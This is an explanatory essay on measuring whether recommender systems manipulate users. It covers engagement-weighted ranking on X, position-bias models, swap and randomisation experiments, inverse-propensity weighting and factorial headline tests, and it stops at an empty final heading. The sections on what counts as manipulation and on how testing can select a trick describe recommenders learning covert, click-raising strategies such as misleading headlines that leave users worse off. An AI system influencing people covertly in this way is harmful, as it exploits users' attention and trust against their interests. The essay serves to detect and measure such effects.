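# Detecting Manipulation by Recommender Systems: Separating Value to Users from the Effects of Order, Framing and Design

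## What recommenders optimise and what would count as manipulation

A recommender system is software that selects, orders and presents items to a user based on predictions about that user. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) lists social media, news aggregators, music and video streaming, online shopping and advertising among its uses. Unlike a search engine, a recommender can present items without a query from the user.

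The companies that run these systems judge them largely by engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent. Engagement data is easy to collect in large amounts, but the same behaviour can have different causes. Someone may click an article because it is useful, because it was at the top of the screen, because the headline left out the key fact, or because it was late and putting the phone down took more effort than carrying on. Until someone separates these causes, the charge that a recommender manipulates its users will be hard to prove or dismiss.

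### From candidates to a feed

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of its ranking code. When a user opens the For You timeline, the software first gathers candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from strangers whose posts match the user's apparent interests. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the 2025 version from the finished timeline back to its sources and found that it gathers about 1,700 candidates. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything older than 48 hours.

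A machine-learning model then estimates, for every remaining post, how likely this particular user is to do each of a number of things with it. X (2026), in the notes to its May 2026 code, lists fifteen such actions. Eleven are broadly welcome: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking, opening the author's profile, watching a video, enlarging a photo, sharing, lingering and following the author. The other four are marking the post "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. The software combines the estimates into one score,

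$$S=\sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability that the user takes action $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight the company gives to that action, negative for things like blocking. Posts with higher scores go nearer the top. Ordering items this way is engagement-based ranking. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that the two ingredients differ in kind: the probabilities are forecasts, which can be right or wrong, while the weights are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth.

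The choice of weights can change which post ranks higher even when users' predicted behaviour stays the same. X's 2023 weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a user has a 30% chance of liking a pleasant post, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 1% chance of replying. Its score is 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.305. An irritating post with a 6% chance of a like, 1% of a repost and 3% of a reply scores 0.03 + 0.01 + 0.405 = 0.445, so it ranks higher. The weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply weight to 5.0. That change alone would lower the pleasant post's score to 0.22 and the irritating post's to 0.19, so the pleasant post would rank higher.

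The weights multiply probabilities for one viewer, not running totals of likes or reports. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the August 2026 code, uses this to rebut a popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which came from dividing the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to have any effect. The weights also change. According to Mick in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the weight on a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December 2026. In the 2025 release, all 30 weights defaulted to zero, and X loaded the real values when the system ran, possibly different ones for different groups of users. Any quoted weight therefore needs a date, and even then it may not apply to every user's feed.

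Other large platforms follow much the same pattern. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, describe a first pass that retrieves candidates, a heavier model that ranks them and a final pass that adjusts for factors such as variety. They add that the score usually includes predicted answers to quality surveys and the outputs of policy classifiers. The pure engagement formula is therefore a simplification, but a fair one, since in their account behavioural data still dominate. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which came out of a workshop with people from seven major platforms, gives part of the reason, reporting that other signals are promising but that scarce or poor data make them hard to use at scale.

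To turn ranked posts into a feed, X's software interleaves them with advertisements and about twenty other kinds of module, such as suggested accounts to follow, many at fixed positions. The interface then adds headlines, thumbnails, like counts and buttons, and determines whether the next video plays automatically. Stray and colleagues treat display and controls as design decisions separate from content selection, but all three affect clicks, which become the training data for the next version of the ranking model.

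### How testing can select a trick

Companies usually choose between versions of a system by A/B test. They split users at random, give one group the current version and the other a modified one, and compare average behaviour. For example, *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes a new way of retrieving candidates on TikTok that, over two launches, raised engagement with the targeted categories of content by about 4.15% and general engagement by 0.0111%. Better retrieval may well have pleased people, but engagement would also have risen if the change had merely made the app harder to stop using.

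Suppose a team tests forty headline styles and keeps those that raise clicks. One of them works by leaving out the fact that would have told most readers they could skip the article. The team may not have noticed or intended this, since they chose the style for its clicks. When engineers retrain the ranking model on the new data, it learns to favour articles with such headlines, and publishers who watch their traffic write more of them. Small gains also compound: a hundred launches that each raise viewing time by 0.1% raise it by about 10.5% in total, even if no single test report contains anything alarming.

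*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes the general version of this argument. Even when each model is optimised only for the next click, repeated training and tuning may push the whole system towards strategies that change users over the long run. The paper's evidence that this happens in practice is circumstantial. Platforms have had to write explicit rules to demote clickbait and angry posts, which suggests that their models had learned to promote them. The paper concedes that supply and demand could explain part of this pattern. The argument shows that such strategies can arise unintentionally and that the usual launch procedure has no step designed to catch them, but finding out how common they are requires measurement.

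### Engagement, value and presentation

Value is how much the recommendations benefit the user, and engagement alone does not measure it. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, give the standard reasons: people reply because they are angry, click because they need more information to judge an item, and watch because they are tempted. They treat value as a hidden variable $V$ and try to estimate $P(V=1\mid\text{behaviours})$, the probability that a user values an item given everything the user did with it. On this view, engagement is evidence about value, and some kinds, such as an explicit like, are better evidence than others, such as a click.

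Economists have an older distinction for the same gap, between revealed and stated preferences. A revealed preference is what a person's choices are taken to show that he or she wants. A stated preference is what the person says he or she wants, or is glad to have seen. Both are imperfect evidence of what the person actually wants. Lazar and colleagues contrast revealed preferences with considered ones, the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. People scrolling a feed at midnight rarely have any of these. Stated preferences can also mislead, because people forget, flatter themselves and answer surveys carelessly.

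Engagement-based feeds can rank posts very differently from feeds based on users' values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants configured feeds around values they had chosen, and the rankings did not correlate with those of their engagement feeds. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises a study of 715 X users, which found that posts at odds with a user's stated values were more likely to reach the For You feed than posts in line with them. This suggests that the feed serves users poorly but doesn't prove it, because a reader can learn something from a post that offends their values.

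A presentation effect is a change in behaviour that comes from how or where the system shows an item, with the item itself unchanged. A little notation keeps this straight. Write

$$Y(\text{item},\ \text{position},\ \text{frame})$$

for what a given user does, say click (1) or not (0), when the system shows that item in that position with that frame. "Frame" covers the headline, image, displayed ratings, autoplay and controls. The effect of position on article A is then $Y(A,1,f)-Y(A,3,f)$: same article, same headline, different slot. The effect of a new headline $f'$ is $Y(A,1,f')-Y(A,1,f)$. To compare the articles themselves, put each in the same slot with as similar a frame as possible. (That last comparison is never perfectly clean, because a headline partly belongs to its article.) A good test changes one argument and holds the other two fixed.

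The expression in brackets has no term for value to the user, and $Y$ does not measure it. The notation also omits the other items on the page. X's ranking model scores each post independently of the other candidates, but a user sees the whole screen, and a dull article may do well next to duller ones. A careful experiment therefore also holds the rest of the page fixed or randomises it.

### Why a log is not an experiment

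For any one user at one moment, only one of these $Y$ values occurs. If Maria saw article A in slot 3, we cannot observe what she would have done with it in slot 1, however much data we collect. That unobserved outcome is a counterfactual, which is what the same user would have done under a different ranking, frame or system.

Random assignment supplies it for groups. If the software in effect tosses a coin to decide who sees A in slot 1 and who sees it in slot 3, then the two groups are alike on average in their interests, their mood and their free time, including everything nobody thought to record. Chance aside, the slot is the only thing left that could make their average behaviour differ. In practice the coin is often a formula. The blogger who read X's August 2026 code found one that sorts every pairing of post and viewer into one of a hundred stable buckets, so that engineers can withhold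 posts from a fixed share of them. (The default share was zero.)

In an ordinary log of what users saw and clicked, positions are not random, because the recommender chose them based on the clicks it expected. Suppose half the users of a news app support a certain football club and click stories about it 20% of the time, wherever the stories appear on the screen. Everyone else clicks them 2% of the time. The recommender has learned this, so it shows the story to supporters in slot 1 and to everyone else in slot 3. The log then shows a click rate of 20% for slot 1 and 2% for slot 3, even though the slot has no effect. If the slots were assigned at random, the rate would be about 11% in both. An analyst who knew which users were supporters could correct for this by comparing slots separately within each group, provided some users in each group had seen the story in each slot. Usually, though,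 the analyst lacks data on some relevant trait, and often nobody knows which one. Li and Gao raise the same objection to misinformation research that relies on observed records, in which the effects of the content's appeal and the algorithm's choices are mixed together.

Reading a recommender's code doesn't reveal its effects either. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the posts' reach could have grown by less than a factor of two or by more than four, depending on how users and the algorithm reacted to each other. Only an experiment could show the actual change.

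Random assignment can identify the cause of a behaviour, but not what the behaviour means. Milli and colleagues compared recommendations sent at random with recommendations chosen by the algorithm. They assumed that the algorithm's choices included more that users valued, but warned that this assumption is rough because, if the algorithm has been optimising for clicks, people may click its choices more for reasons unrelated to value.

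### Four features of manipulation

So an experiment can show that a slot or a headline changed what people did. Whether that counts as manipulation is a separate question, and philosophers and legislators have their own definitions. Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They do not combine the four into a formula, but each suggests something researchers could try to measure.

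A system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. In a causal diagram, a path runs from the system's actions, through the change in the person, to the reward. A recommender rewarded for engagement over many weeks has an incentive to make its users more predictable, or more attached to long video series, if it can. A longer reward period gives it more opportunity to do so. Identifying these incentives mostly requires knowing the training set-up, which outsiders seldom see in full. An experiment on users can establish one link in the path by showing that a given change in presentation raises the quantity the operator rewards. A system may also have an incentive it doesn't act on, because the model is too weak or has too little data to find the strategy.

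Intent is meant to separate systems that reliably act on such an incentive from those that occasionally do so by accident. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as planning around how its behaviour affects its objective, which implies nothing about machine minds. One test they discuss is to change what an action leads to and see whether the system adapts. This is an experiment on the recommender, so it needs the operator's cooperation. Click data from users, however well randomised, cannot settle whether a system has intent, and there is no agreed standard for what would. The notion is also awkward to apply to the headline team above, because the team and its software together reliably chose what raised clicks, yet no one involved planned to mislead anybody.

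To measure covertness, researchers have to find out how far users are unaware of the way the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness. A user who knows about the influence has been persuaded if he or she accepts it, and coerced if not. Researchers can ask users what they believe decides the order of their feed, but people may guess wrong, and the question itself may make them think of influence. A better design would tell a random half of users how the feed works and test whether the effect is smaller for them. Neither method settles how much a person has to understand before an influence stops being covert, since almost everyone knows that feeds are personalised but almost no one could list the fifteen predictions.

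That leaves harm, where experiments can contribute most but are also most open to dispute. On the definition Carroll and colleagues take up, an action harms someone who would have been better off on balance without it. Random assignment is designed to test this kind of counterfactual, but somebody has to choose which outcome to measure (mood, knowledge, sleep, regret) and what to compare the system with. The alternative could be a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all, and a system might look harmful against one of these and harmless against another. Not every change in a person counts as harm, since people change anyway and a decent news feed is supposed to change what its readers believe. A randomised comparison can produce a number only after somebody has made these choices.

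### Two articles

For example, a news app might show article B, a sensational story, in slot 1 and article A, a useful one, in slot 3. If 12% of the users who open the app click B and 6% click A, a model that ranks articles by these rates without correcting for position would keep B in slot 1.

In the notation above, the log contains the average of $Y(B,1,f_B)$, which is 0.12, and the average of $Y(A,3,f_A)$, which is 0.06. The article, the slot and the headline all differ between the two, so the gap doesn't show which article is worth more to its readers. Averages for A in slot 1 and B in slot 3 would help, but the app never tried those arrangements. The log also doesn't record which article is "sensational" and which is "useful", since those labels come only from the description of the example. A first step in interpreting the gap would be to find out how many readers looked as far down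 as slot 3.

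## Separating an item's appeal from its place in the list

A user who doesn't click article A in slot 3 may have read the headline and decided not to click, or may never have scrolled that far, and the log looks the same either way. Most methods for handling this problem come from web search, where engineers trying to learn from clicks met it early. These methods usually start by splitting the chance of a click into the chance that the user looks at the item and the chance that the user clicks after looking.

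### The position-based model

In full, the split is

$$P(\text{click})=P(\text{look})\,P(\text{click}\mid\text{look})+P(\text{no look})\,P(\text{click}\mid\text{no look})$$

Apart from stray taps, nobody clicks a headline without looking at it, so the second term is zero. Now assume that the chance of looking depends only on the slot $k$, and that the chance of clicking after a look depends only on the item $i$. This gives the position-based model:

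$$P(\text{click on } i \text{ in slot } k)=p_k\,a_i$$

Here $p_k$ is the examination probability of the slot and $a_i$ is the appeal of the item. (Papers on search call them "propensity" and "relevance".)

Suppose the news app's operator has established that $p_1=1.0$ and $p_3=0.4$. B's click rate of 12% in slot 1 then gives it an appeal of 0.12/1.0 = 0.12, and A's 6% in slot 3 gives it 0.06/0.4 = 0.15, so A has the higher appeal despite its lower click rate. If the app swapped the two, the model predicts that 15% of users would click A in slot 1 and 4.8% would click B in slot 3.

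The reversal depends on the share of users who looked at slot 3 being 0.4. If half had looked, A's appeal would be 0.12, equal to B's, and if more than half had, B's would be higher again.

Slot 1's examination probability of 1.0, however, is only a convention. Halving every examination probability and doubling every appeal would leave the predicted clicks unchanged, so click data determine only the ratios between the slots' examination probabilities. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) point out in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* that these ratios are enough for comparing rankings. A's appeal of 0.15 is therefore best read as the click rate A would have in slot 1.

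### Reading from the top

The position-based model treats a look at slot 3 as unrelated to what was in slots 1 and 2. In the cascade model, the user starts at the top, considers each item in turn, clicks the first one that appeals and leaves. If $a_j$ is the appeal of whatever occupies slot $j$, then

$$P(\text{click in slot } k)=a_k\prod_{j<k}(1-a_j)$$

The product is the chance that the user has not stopped at a higher item, so whether they examine an item depends on the items above it as well as its slot.

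The cascade model can change the answer for the two articles. If the story in slot 2 has an appeal of 0.10, a user reaches slot 3 with probability 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.792, and A's appeal is 0.06/0.792, or about 0.076. That is well below B's 0.12, so under this model the raw click rates ranked the two articles correctly. The log isn't enough to tell which model is right, but an experiment that puts A in slot 1 is. A should get clicks there from 15% of users under the position-based model and from under 8% under the cascade model.

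In an early experiment of this kind, *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell and Taylor (2008) altered the order of results on a major search engine and compared four explanations of how the clicks changed. The cascade fitted best for the early ranks. A simple decay of attention down the page fitted poorly, as did the idea that some people click the top result whatever it is. The cascade makes sense for web search, where people often want one particular page and stop when they find it, but someone reading a feed has less reason to stop after the first good item.

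The cascade model did worse at Thumbtack, a marketplace where people look for plumbers, cleaners and wedding planners. In *Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine*, Demsyn-Jones (2022) calls the model's literal form easy to refute. It assumes that customers read down the list until something appeals to them, but some left without contacting anyone or viewing the whole list. Others contacted several professionals, and about 30% of those who contacted exactly two contacted the lower-ranked one first. Thumbtack used the position-based model because it was flexible enough to fit most customer behavior, though it was less realistic than some alternatives.

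### Clicking because the list said so

In both models, a user who looks at an item reacts to it the same way wherever it appears in the list. The trust-bias model drops this assumption, since users may click highly ranked items partly because they expect the software to have put the best ones first.

One way to write this down begins with mistakes. Joachims and colleagues suppose that a user who looks at a wanted item clicks it with probability $\epsilon^+$, and that a user who looks at an unwanted item clicks it anyway with probability $\epsilon^-$. To allow for trust, let both numbers vary with the slot. If $r_i$ is the share of users who want item $i$ on its merits, then

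$$P(\text{click})=p_k\left[\epsilon_k^+r_i+\epsilon_k^-(1-r_i)\right]=\alpha_k r_i+\beta_k$$

with $\alpha_k=p_k(\epsilon_k^+-\epsilon_k^-)$ and $\beta_k=p_k\epsilon_k^-$. Dividing the click rate by the examination probability no longer recovers $r_i$. The analyst has to subtract $\beta_k$ and then divide by $\alpha_k$, which is the kind of "affine" correction in the title of *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020).

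Suppose 4% of the users who look at slot 1 and don't want the article click it anyway because it is at the top, and nobody does this in slot 3. Then B's 12% includes some of these clicks, and the share of users who want B after looking at it is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.96, or about 8.3%. A's share is still 15%. If the app now swapped the two articles, A's click rate in slot 3 would be 33% of its rate in slot 1, while B's would be only 28%. Under the position-based model, both figures would be 40%. An operator can check the simpler model by measuring the drop separately for strong and weak items. If the ratios differ, something other than attention is affecting the click rates.

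Why users favour higher slots matters in judging whether a ranking is manipulative. They may overlook slot 3 because the order of the list directs their attention elsewhere. But if they click slot 1 because they trust the platform's judgement, an operator who ranks by some other standard is exploiting that trust.

### Three ways to measure examination

The most direct method is to show some users the list in random order. Over enough lists, the items in slot 1 will then be just as appealing, on average, as those in slot 3. If slot 1 gets a click rate of 10% and slot 3 gets 4%, the examination ratio is 0.4.

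Shuffling gives the users in the experiment a much worse list. Demsyn-Jones also objects that people who notice the order makes no sense may stop trusting it and start reading everything evenly. The experiment would then measure how people use a random list rather than the real one.

Swapping disturbs less. Joachims and colleagues keep the normal ranking but, for a random fraction of searches, exchange the item at one fixed "landmark" rank with the item at another. Follow one item, $i$, through a swap between slots 1 and 3:

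$$\frac{P(\text{click}\mid\text{moved to slot 3})}{P(\text{click}\mid\text{left in slot 1})}=\frac{p_3\,a_i}{p_1\,a_i}=\frac{p_3}{p_1}$$

The item's appeal cancels out, so it doesn't need to be known. The same holds for averages over thousands of different items, because the searches that got the swap were chosen at random. On a live search engine for scientific articles, the researchers spent seven days swapping the top result with the result at a random rank between 1 and 21. After smoothing, the examination probabilities fell with rank to a minimum of about 0.12.

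Even a single swap between ranks 1 and 21 gives somebody a poor top result. Thumbtack therefore exchanged mostly neighbours: 1 with 2, 2 with 3 and so on. Multiplying the ratios along the chain gives every slot relative to the first, since $p_3/p_1=(p_2/p_1)(p_3/p_2)$. Half of the site's traffic took part, divided evenly among eleven possible swaps. For each pair, Demsyn-Jones averaged the contact rates of both professionals in the upper slot and compared this with the average for the same two in the lower slot. (For articles A and B, those averages would be 13.5% and 5.4%, which again gives 0.4.)

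Examination dropped steeply over the first few positions, but much less than Thumbtack had estimated from its ordinary logs. The old estimates had mixed the effect of position with the effect of quality, because better professionals tended to be at the top. As a result, the company had been giving too much credit for contacts at the bottom of the list and too little for those at the top. Examination was slightly higher at position 10, the last on the first page, than at position 9.

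The third method needs no new disruption. Companies change their ranking models all the time and often run two at once in an A/B test, so the same item regularly appears in different slots for reasons unrelated to the user. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, call using such data "intervention harvesting". The analyst searches the logs for items that one model would put in slot 1, for example, and another in slot 3. The item's slot then depended on which model handled the search, as in a swap. If one model handled 9,000 searches and the other 1,000, the analyst divides the clicks under each model by the number of searches it handled, then compares the rates.

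All of this requires that the choice of model not depend on who is searching or for what. An A/B test guarantees this, but comparing last month's model with this month's does not. If the old model ran during an election campaign and the new one ran after it, readers' interests will have changed along with the order of the stories.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on two search engines. The first, for scientific papers, used three ranking models for some 53,000 searches in the summer of 2018, half of them with deliberate swaps for comparison. The harvested estimates mostly fell within the margin of error of the swap estimates and were more precise, because 93% of documents had moved between models and could contribute to the estimates. The second was Google Drive's search box, where two models gave identical top five results for three quarters of the 877,689 searches. The harvested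 estimates still came close to those from a swap experiment run in a different period with a different ranking model, while raw click rates by position were far off.

### Weighting the clicks

With the examination probabilities in hand, the correction is simple. A click in slot 3, where only 40% of users look, counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5 clicks. If $N$ users had the item somewhere on their page, $c_t$ is 1 when user $t$ clicked it and 0 otherwise, and $k_t$ is the slot where it appeared for that user, then

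$$\hat a_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{c_t}{p_{k_t}}$$

This method is called inverse-propensity weighting. Each term has an expected value of $p_k a_i/p_k=a_i$, so the estimate is right on average if the position-based model holds and every $p_k$ is correct and above zero. The method can't estimate the appeal of an item that nobody could have seen, because that item gets no clicks however appealing it is.

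Joachims and colleagues use the same weights to grade a ranking that no user has seen yet. For every click in the log, they take the rank that the new ranking $S$ would give the clicked item, and divide it by the examination probability of the slot where the user saw it:

$$\hat R(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{searches}}\ \sum_{\text{clicked } y}\frac{\text{rank}(y\mid S)}{p_{\text{slot}(y)}}$$

A lower total is better because it means the items people wanted are nearer the top. The sum excludes items without a click, which is convenient because a missing click is ambiguous.

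The price is noise. For one user, the weighted click has a variance of

$$\frac{a_i}{p_k}-a_i^2$$

which grows quickly as examination falls. With an appeal of 0.15 it is about 0.13 in slot 1, 0.35 in slot 3 and 1.23 in a slot with an examination probability of 0.12. An operator would need nearly ten times as many users to measure an article's appeal in that last slot as precisely as in slot 1. Even for A and B the noise matters. With 1,000 users, the gap of 0.03 between their appeals has a standard error of about 0.021, so the reversal could easily be luck. With 10,000 the standard error is about 0.007, and the reversal is fairly safe, provided the 0.4 is right.

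A common remedy is clipping, which raises any examination probability below a chosen threshold to that threshold. This stops a few clicks far down the page from dominating the result, but brings back some of the bias. A threshold of 0.5 would cut A's estimated appeal to 0.12 and eliminate its lead. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, ignoring position worked better than weighting without clipping when there were few clicks. With more data, the weighted method approached the quality of a model trained on human ratings, while the unweighted one hardly improved. Joachims and colleagues also found that understating small examination probabilities can do a lot of damage, while overstating them does little.

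A ranking model trained on 21 days of clicks from a live search engine, weighted to correct for position, beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking on 87 searches, lost on 48 and tied on 83. The test used interleaving, which merges two rankings into one list and counts whose results people click. Against a model trained on the same clicks without weights, it won on 95 searches, lost on 60 and tied on 102. Thumbtack had similar results with real customers. When it corrected its professionals' past contact rates for position, the share of visitors who found a match rose 1.7%, and when it weighted the training data, the share rose a further 0.9%. Both launches included other changes, so the corrections may not account for all of the gains.

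### How much does position matter?

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how the arrangement of Google's results affects clicks, without Google's help. Their browser extension randomly rearranged the results page for each search before the user saw it, and kept the same arrangement if the user repeated the search or reloaded the page. Rearranging the page took around 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks. The researchers excluded each person's first four days, in case knowing they were in a study changed their behavior at first. They also excluded clicks where the extension might have misread the page, which left 45,625.

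The top result got a click 43% of the time in Google's own order, 24% when the extension moved it to second, and about 16% when the extension moved it to third. The second result lost 39% of its clicks when it moved to third. On average, whichever result was first got the most clicks, but Google's usual top result got more clicks in that position than the others did, so the content of the results also mattered.

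These numbers fit the position-based model reasonably well. The top result kept 56% of its clicks in slot 2 and about 37% in slot 3, which implies that slot 3 gets roughly two thirds as much examination as slot 2. The second result, moving between those same slots, kept 61%. (A cascade in which appeal varies from search to search might produce similar figures, so this is weak evidence for the model.)

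Shopping offers and advertisements also drew clicks away from the top result. For searches where Google normally displayed a box of shopping offers, the researchers compared pages with and without the box and the advertisements. Adding both and moving the top result down one place reduced its clicks by 66%, more than either change alone. Only 3.2% of the clicks came from such searches. The volunteers were people the researchers knew or had contacted personally, and nearly all the data came from Google, so the exact percentages may not hold for other users or sites. Still, the European Commission reported a similar drop for a two-place move in Britain when it investigated how Google had placed its own shopping service.

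### Attention or trust

Items further down a page may get fewer clicks because they are less appealing or because of their position, and a study of hotel searches helps to separate the two causes. From November 2012 to June 2013, the travel site Expedia randomly assigned people to see hotels either in random order or in its usual ranking. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) analysed 166,036 of these searches, about a third in random order. Hotels nearer the top got more clicks even when their position was unrelated to their quality. A hotel in the top five was about 6 percentage points more likely to be clicked than a similar one below twentieth place.

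Once people had clicked a hotel in the random lists, they were about equally likely to book it whether it was near the top or the bottom. About 7% of clicks led to a booking, and the estimated difference between the top five places and those below twentieth was 0.009 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.28. Hotels higher in the list still sold more rooms, but only because more people had opened their pages. Under Expedia's usual ranking, clicks on higher hotels were more likely to lead to bookings, as one would expect if the better hotels are at the top.

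This comparison could miss a real loss from low position, because Expedia randomised the order of the hotels but users chose what to click. Those who scroll to thirtieth place may be more patient or more serious about booking than those who stop at the first, and their greater readiness to book could hide the loss. Expedia also released only searches with at least one click, and overrepresented those that ended in a booking. Ursu argues that this does not invalidate the comparison between positions, but the results may not hold for people who clicked nothing.

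Ursu's other test examines more directly whether people click higher hotels because they trust the ranking. Expedia reserved the 5th, 11th, 17th and 23rd places for advertisements for unnamed discount hotels. When an advertisement appeared, it pushed the hotel that would have been there one place down the screen, but the hotel kept its place in the ranking. If people clicked higher hotels because they took the ranking as a sign of quality, the advertisement should have made no difference. The displaced hotel got fewer clicks, which suggests that position matters because looking further down the list takes effort. (X's timeline also puts modules at fixed positions, so X could run the same test on posts.) The journal version of *The Power of Rankings* puts the average effect of position at $1.92, compared with $2.64 in the dissertation. Earlier estimates for hotels, from data without random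 order, went as high as $35.

A social media experiment also points to attention. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of the site's feed of popular posts, each with ten posts, and asked them to pick one to three they would like to read more about. The researchers rotated the same ten posts through the ten places, so that each post kept nearly the same neighbours wherever it appeared. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of selection by about 40%. At that rate, a post that 20% of people would pick at the top would be picked by about 13% in the lower places.

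Only 27 of the 585 participants named position as a reason for their choices, while 550 named the content of the post. Participants were less likely to choose lower posts, but when they were asked to rate posts for relevance, trustworthiness and quality, the ratings did not differ significantly by rank. The test was mild, because all ten posts were within easy reach in a screenshot and participants had to choose something. Attention probably falls faster on a real feed, where the sixth post may be several screens down. The experiment comes close to measuring covertness, since position changed choices and few people mentioned it, but someone can know that top posts generally get more attention and still not list position as a reason.

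### Where the model breaks

Everything so far assumes that people read a list more or less downwards. A grid of film posters has no obvious second place, and people may look first at the middle or the left-hand column. For this reason, Thumbtack measured its horizontal panel of three professionals separately from its main list. A swap test still works on a grid, but every layout and screen size needs its own set of examination probabilities.

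Video feeds that fill the screen fit the model even less well. Each video gets the user's full attention for at least a moment, so the chance that a user sees the third video is the chance that they are still there after the second, which depends on how good the first two were. The outcome is also measured in seconds watched instead of clicks, and a video can gain seconds simply because the user was slow to swipe. A cascade model in which users leave when they are bored, rather than when they are satisfied, would describe these feeds more closely.

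Personalised lists cause a different problem, because the users who look at a low slot are not a random sample. Suppose the 40% of users who reach slot 3 are keen readers, 15% of whom click A, while only 5% of other users would click it if they saw it. In slot 3, A gets 0.4 × 15% = 6%, as before. In slot 1 it would get 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 5% = 9%, not the 15% that the model predicts, and B would still be ahead. Swapping A between the two slots would reveal the error, because A would get two thirds as many clicks in slot 3 as in slot 1, not 40% as many. Applying an examination ratio measured on other articles would hide it.

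Examination can also depend on the item. Suppose B has a lurid photograph that 70% of users notice even in slot 3, and 8.4% of users click it there. Dividing by the usual 0.4 gives an appeal of 0.21, nearly double the true figure of 0.12. Measuring the effect of headlines and images on their own requires experiments that hold the slot fixed. A partial remedy is to let the examination rate vary with the circumstances. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) extends the use of past rankings in this way, which requires estimating more quantities from the same clicks.

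Randomising can make results worse for users, though careful designs keep the harm small. The share of visitors who contacted a professional was 0.47% lower in the half of Thumbtack's traffic that took part in the swaps than in the other half, a difference that could be due to chance. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues report that an experiment with heavier rearrangement on Bing, part of the European Commission's Google investigation, had to end after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality.

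### Appeal and value

Even if the operator has estimated appeal correctly, at 0.15 for A and 0.12 for B, those figures don't measure value to users. The same calculation could just as well have given the sensational story the higher appeal, and the operator would then have promoted it with more confidence than before the correction.

Joachims and colleagues prove that, given enough data, mistaken clicks don't change which ranking is chosen. The proof assumes that people who look at an item they don't want are equally likely to click it by mistake, whatever the item is. A misleading headline violates that assumption. Suppose 15% of readers want an honest article and nobody clicks it by mistake. Only 5% want a second article, but its headline tricks 15% of the rest into clicking. The second article's appeal is 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.95, or about 0.19, so it ranks above the honest one, whose appeal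 is 0.15. Collecting more clicks makes these figures more precise but doesn't correct the ranking.

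## Testing the effects of headlines, images, displayed ratings and autoplay

To test whether a headline tricks people into clicking, an experimenter has to change the headline but not the article, then ask the people who clicked whether they were glad they did. Companies test different headlines all the time, but they ask that follow-up question much less often.

### Crossing articles with headlines

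In a factorial test, the software randomises the item and the frame independently, so every item appears with every frame. The news app could write a plain headline and a vivid one for each of its two articles and show each of the four combinations to a random quarter of its users, always in slot 1. After reading, users answer a question such as "Was this worth your time?", and a click counts as welcome if the answer is yes.

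Suppose the results look like this, with B's vivid headline being the sensational one it has had all along:

| Article and headline | Clicks per 100 views | Share welcome | Welcome clicks | Unwelcome clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, plain | 7 | 60% | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| B, vivid | 12 | 30% | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| A, plain | 15 | 70% | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| A, vivid | 18 | 75% | 13.5 | 4.5 |

B's vivid headline adds 5 clicks per 100 views, which would easily win an ordinary A/B test, but welcome clicks fall from 4.2 to 3.6 and unwelcome clicks triple. A's vivid headline adds 3 clicks, all welcome, perhaps because the plain headline undersold the article. Judged by welcome clicks, the app should use the vivid headline for A and the plain one for B, even though the vivid one gets more clicks on both.

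The vivid headline's 30% welcome share (B) isn't directly comparable with the plain headline's 60%, because the two headlines attract different readers. If everyone who clicks the plain headline would also click the vivid one, and the vivid one brought in five more people per 100 views who don't care for the article, the welcome share would fall from 60% to 35% even though nobody's opinion of the article had changed. Random assignment makes the two groups of viewers comparable, but not the two groups of clickers, which is why the table counts welcome clicks per 100 views. In the example the share fell further, to 30%, so the vivid headline must also have lost at least 0.6 welcome clicks per 100 views, either by putting off people who would have enjoyed the article or by promising them so much that the article disappointed them.

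The harm is also much harder to detect than the gain. By the usual standards (5% significance and 80% power), the app needs about 540 views of each headline to detect the 5 extra clicks. It needs about 16,300 views of each to detect the drop in welcome clicks, even if every reader answers the question. A team could have good evidence that a headline gets more clicks long before it could know that the headline leaves readers worse off.

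### Rating before and after

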